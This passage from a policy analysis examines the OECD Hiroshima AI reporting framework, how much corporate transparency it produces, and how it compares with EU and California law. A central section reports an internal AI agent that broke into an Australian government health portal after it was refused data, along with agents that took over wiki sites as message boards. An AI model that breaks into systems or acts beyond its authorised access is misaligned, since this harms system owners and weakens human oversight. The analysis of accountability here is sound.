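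Wide participation makes the other benefits possible. *How are AI developers managing risks?* could describe what 20 organisations do about provenance or incident response only because they had all answered the same questions. A company new to the subject can read how Microsoft follows up repairs after an incident and copy the parts that suit it. Over time, companies may come to agree on what a decent answer looks like, and legislators can then write that into law with less resistance. The OECD describes the reports as a sign of a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency that supplements regulation.

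Business at OECD, through which business groups advise the organisation, supports the framework for similar reasons. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) calls the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. The group emphasises that companies share information at their own discretion, and that compatible rules make it easier to work across borders. It published the statement on 14 April, the day before the first reports were due, so it was expressing a hope rather than assessing how the scheme had worked.

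Salesforce filed a report in 2025 and contributed to Version 2.0. In a July 2026 post on the OECD's blog, Paula Goldman, the company's chief ethical and humane use officer, argued that AI agents have lengthened the chain between the company that trains a model and the people it affects. Model developers, cloud providers, data brokers and the businesses that deploy agents can each add a gap in accountability. If every country also defines risk and transparency differently, it becomes even harder to work out who should have done what. Goldman therefore supports a common language, but she also wants governments to play an active part in how AI develops.

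There is one more argument, familiar from the dispute over scoring, which is that companies might write more honestly when nobody grades their reports.

The argument about reach is very good, and the one about shared norms is plausible, since companies in Tokyo, Paris and California now answer the same questions. The argument about candour has less support in the reports. Lenient rules may allow candour, but they have not done much to produce it among the largest developers, whose candour would matter most. Several of them wrote general statements or supplied links, while the frankest answers came mostly from organisations like Data Privacy and AI and Preferred Networks.

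### The danger of a public relations exercise

Bogen and her co-authors support the framework, but they warn that unless outsiders understand how companies carry out the practices they describe, both readers and companies may come to see the reports as one more compliance effort or "public relations exercise".

The incentives make the warning plausible. A company gets the same listing whether its answers are precise or empty, but precise answers give critics something to check. If few customers read closely enough to tell the difference, a communications department has good reason to prefer empty answers. In an article on the OECD's blog, Salesforce promises to turn transparency into a "competitive advantage". That is a reasonable hope if buyers can compare what companies do, but otherwise the advantage goes to the companies that write best.

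A company can describe its policies truthfully and still leave out how often it followed them. Bogen and colleagues note that the framework is meant to document companies' approaches rather than evaluate how well they work, and that this limits its use for accountability.

Nearly all the supporters and critics cited here accept that public reports alone will not secure good risk management. They disagree mainly about whether the reports make binding rules more or less likely. The reports could bring such rules closer by giving legislators a tested set of questions and companies some practice in answering them. But a government under pressure from industry could also cite the published reports as proof that binding rules are unnecessary. There is no good evidence yet for either effect.

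### OpenAI's answer on incidents and the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Readers can compare what the company told the OECD about incidents with what it did in this one.

In April 2025, OpenAI answered yes to question 4f, on sharing incident information and reporting it publicly. It wrote that "when appropriate" it communicates directly with stakeholders such as business customers, partners and researchers, makes regulatory or legal disclosures "where required", and publishes posts about incidents with a broader impact. It said it weighs transparency against security and confidentiality. The answer contains no deadline and no promise to notify a system's owner if an OpenAI model enters or damages the system. Its examples of stakeholders do not include governments.

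Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

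| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability is real |
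| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

(ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents and OpenAI both put it in June.)

The harm was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data were aggregated medical statistics and included nobody's personal records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The Australian government objected mainly to the delay. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own security team had recorded the incident. The government was also slow, leaving the email unread for a day and a half and then taking more than a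 week to get it to the prime minister's office.

The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found, and offered a briefing. Researchers normally report flaws in other people's software this way, and it matches OpenAI's answer to question 4e, which mentions "coordinated disclosure practices for vulnerabilities". OpenAI seems to have followed its existing routine, although its agent had already exploited the vulnerability, which put the company in a different position from a researcher who had only found one.

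During the same weeks, OpenAI was calling for more openness. On 5 September it acknowledged that its agents had taken over wiki sites as message boards and said such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It also said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing this kind of information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. By 5 September it had known about the Medicare portal for more than three weeks, and it emailed Canberra five days later.

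#### Whether OpenAI broke its word

OpenAI's conduct was consistent with its answer to question 4f, because the answer committed it to very little. The phrase "when appropriate" covers a phone call the next morning as well as an email after 12 weeks. OpenAI did eventually communicate directly with the agency, and it later published a post about the incident.

OpenAI's answer under 2a, on steps to address risks, is harder to reconcile with the events. It wrote that for advanced agents it runs real-time evaluations through "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior". Nothing stopped the agent on 19 June, and OpenAI found the breach by looking back through what it described as billions of runs. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary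 hearing in Sydney on 6 October that it had since added monitoring so that staff could immediately stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. That suggests earlier monitoring did not do this, at least for internal training.

Even so, the sentence under 2a was probably not false. OpenAI may have meant the agents it had released to customers, and it vouched for the answer only as of April 2025, 14 months before the breach. By then, the report's yearly update was two months overdue. The OECD lists OpenAI's next report as published on 2 October 2026, just over a week after Albanese's announcement.

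#### Who held OpenAI to account

Australia held OpenAI accountable through ordinary political means. Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told reporters that the company had taken "way too long". A government taskforce is examining whether the breach was illegal, and ABC News reported that its inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it should have handled its response better. Kwon then answered questions from a parliamentary committee. Altman did not attend, as Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

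This case has every part of Bovens's definition: a company explaining itself, a committee with the right to question it, a public judgement, and possible penalties. The Hiroshima report seems to have played no part, though someone may have raised it in private. News accounts of the ministers' statements and the hearing do not mention the report. There is also no public sign that the OECD asked OpenAI for an extra submission, although OECD rules allow this and Australia is a member.

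A committee member who had the report could have used it to ask Kwon what "when appropriate" had meant between 12 August and 10 September, or whether the monitoring described under 2a had ever covered agents in training. A company's attested public answers are useful in a hearing, but only if someone there knows they exist.

### Three proposed repairs

Bogen and colleagues propose several changes that would strengthen the reports, and the Medicare case is a reasonable test of three of them.

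One option is for companies to disclose any independent audits of their reports. This would help readers separate tested claims from untested ones without making the OECD an inspector, but how much it helps depends heavily on what the auditor examined. OpenAI told the OECD in 2025 that an independent third party audits its security measures at least once a year, but it did not name the auditor or give any findings. An audit of that kind would normally concentrate on keeping intruders out of OpenAI's systems, whereas the trouble in June came from an agent getting into someone else's. A reader who saw only the word "audited" could have been falsely reassured.

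Another option is for governments and large deployers to count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI, choose partners or hand out funding. This is probably the most powerful of the three, because it gives somebody a reason to read the answers and the company a reason to improve them. A government buyer could refuse to accept "when appropriate", ask for a number of days and put that number in the contract. But a buyer looks after its own interests. A contract between OpenAI and another customer would not have protected Services Australia, which was the victim of an agent working on an internal task at OpenAI. Purchasing rules could also favour large companies that can afford to write a polished report.

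The last is to require an update after a major change, such as a big jump in capability or a major incident, instead of only once a year. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed also doubted that a yearly cycle was right. In this case, an update would have let readers compare OpenAI's explanation with its earlier promises in one place. But Marles himself called the impact "relatively minor", so a company left to judge for itself what counts as "major" could have decided that no update was required. An update would also have come after the government already knew, unless the rule set a deadline that ran from the day of discovery.

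*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. It considers how compulsory reporting above a threshold can work alongside voluntary reporting, and how to treat near misses, events that could have done serious harm but did not. The Medicare breach was close to a near miss. A rule that covered only actual damage would not require a report of it, but the breach showed that an agent would break into a government system when refused data, which other governments would surely want to know.

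None of these changes would stop a company from writing a vague answer about incidents. The simplest remedy is to ask a narrower question. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) looks at whether companies have a framework for reporting serious incidents and whether they have committed to notify governments. For Meta, it found no information on either. The OECD could ask organisations how many days they allow themselves to notify the owner of an affected system. It could also start using its existing power to request an extra submission, which would need no change to the rules.

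### What binding disclosure adds

The European Union and California both have laws that make large developers disclose how they manage the most serious risks. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with extra duties for the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice details how companies can meet those duties, but the Act binds them whether or not they sign the code. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

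| | OECD reporting framework | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Nobody | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Nobody | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
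| Deadline for a serious incident | None | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Heaviest penalty | Removal from the HAIP brand page | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Meta has never filed an OECD report, and in July 2025 it declined to sign the EU's code. It has no duty to report to the OECD, so by staying out of that scheme it tells the OECD nothing. But its duties under the Act are the same whether or not it signs the code, and it has to show the European Commission another way of meeting them.

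The laws also let officials check what a company writes. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and it can fine a company that supplies misleading information. In California, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue them if they don't.

It is less certain that either law would have brought the Medicare breach to light sooner. SB 53 covers a short list of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposed some aggregated statistics would probably not qualify. The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but this one happened outside Europe, caused little harm and involved an internal agent. The Next Web noticed a similar gap with the wiki incident, which did not clearly fit the code's categories of security breaches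 and serious harm. A report to EU or Californian authorities would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting there, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Binding rules do not always lead to more public disclosure. Companies send much of what they prepare under the EU's code to the AI Office, which does not publish it. The OECD publishes everything it receives, which is an advantage over the European system for researchers and small customers.

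#### How far a company can reuse a report

Companies can reuse evidence gathered for EU law in their OECD reports more easily than the other way round. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe a comparison by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. It found that 80% of the questions in Version 2.0 concern requirements that the EU's rules also cover, and that 58% of these have strong or partial alignment. Somewhat less than half of all the questions therefore align at least partly with EU law, so a company that has already collected evidence for the EU can answer much of the OECD's form from its files.

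A company that starts with the OECD's form will have a description of its governance and perhaps a list of its safeguards, which is a useful first draft. It will still lack the test results and risk analysis for each model that the EU expects, and the reports on new models that California requires before release.

California's SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban is not limited to documents that the law requires, so it could plausibly apply to what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic writes in an OECD report about, say, biological weapons. If so, companies could be penalized in California for some false or misleading answers, even though the OECD will not check them.

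#### Japan's softer law

Japan's 2025 AI law does not make the reports compulsory, although Japan began the Hiroshima process and has supplied many of them. The law mainly promotes AI research and use. Under it, the government must prepare guidelines in line with international norms, which gives the Hiroshima code an indirect role, and businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law contains no fines.

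While parliament was still debating the bill, Ema and colleagues asked interviewees in Japan how it should fit with the reporting framework. The law did not settle the question, and reporting to the OECD remains voluntary. But the law does give Japan a body that can question a company about its conduct, which the OECD scheme lacks in practice. A Japanese official investigating a harmful AI product could start with what the company told the OECD.
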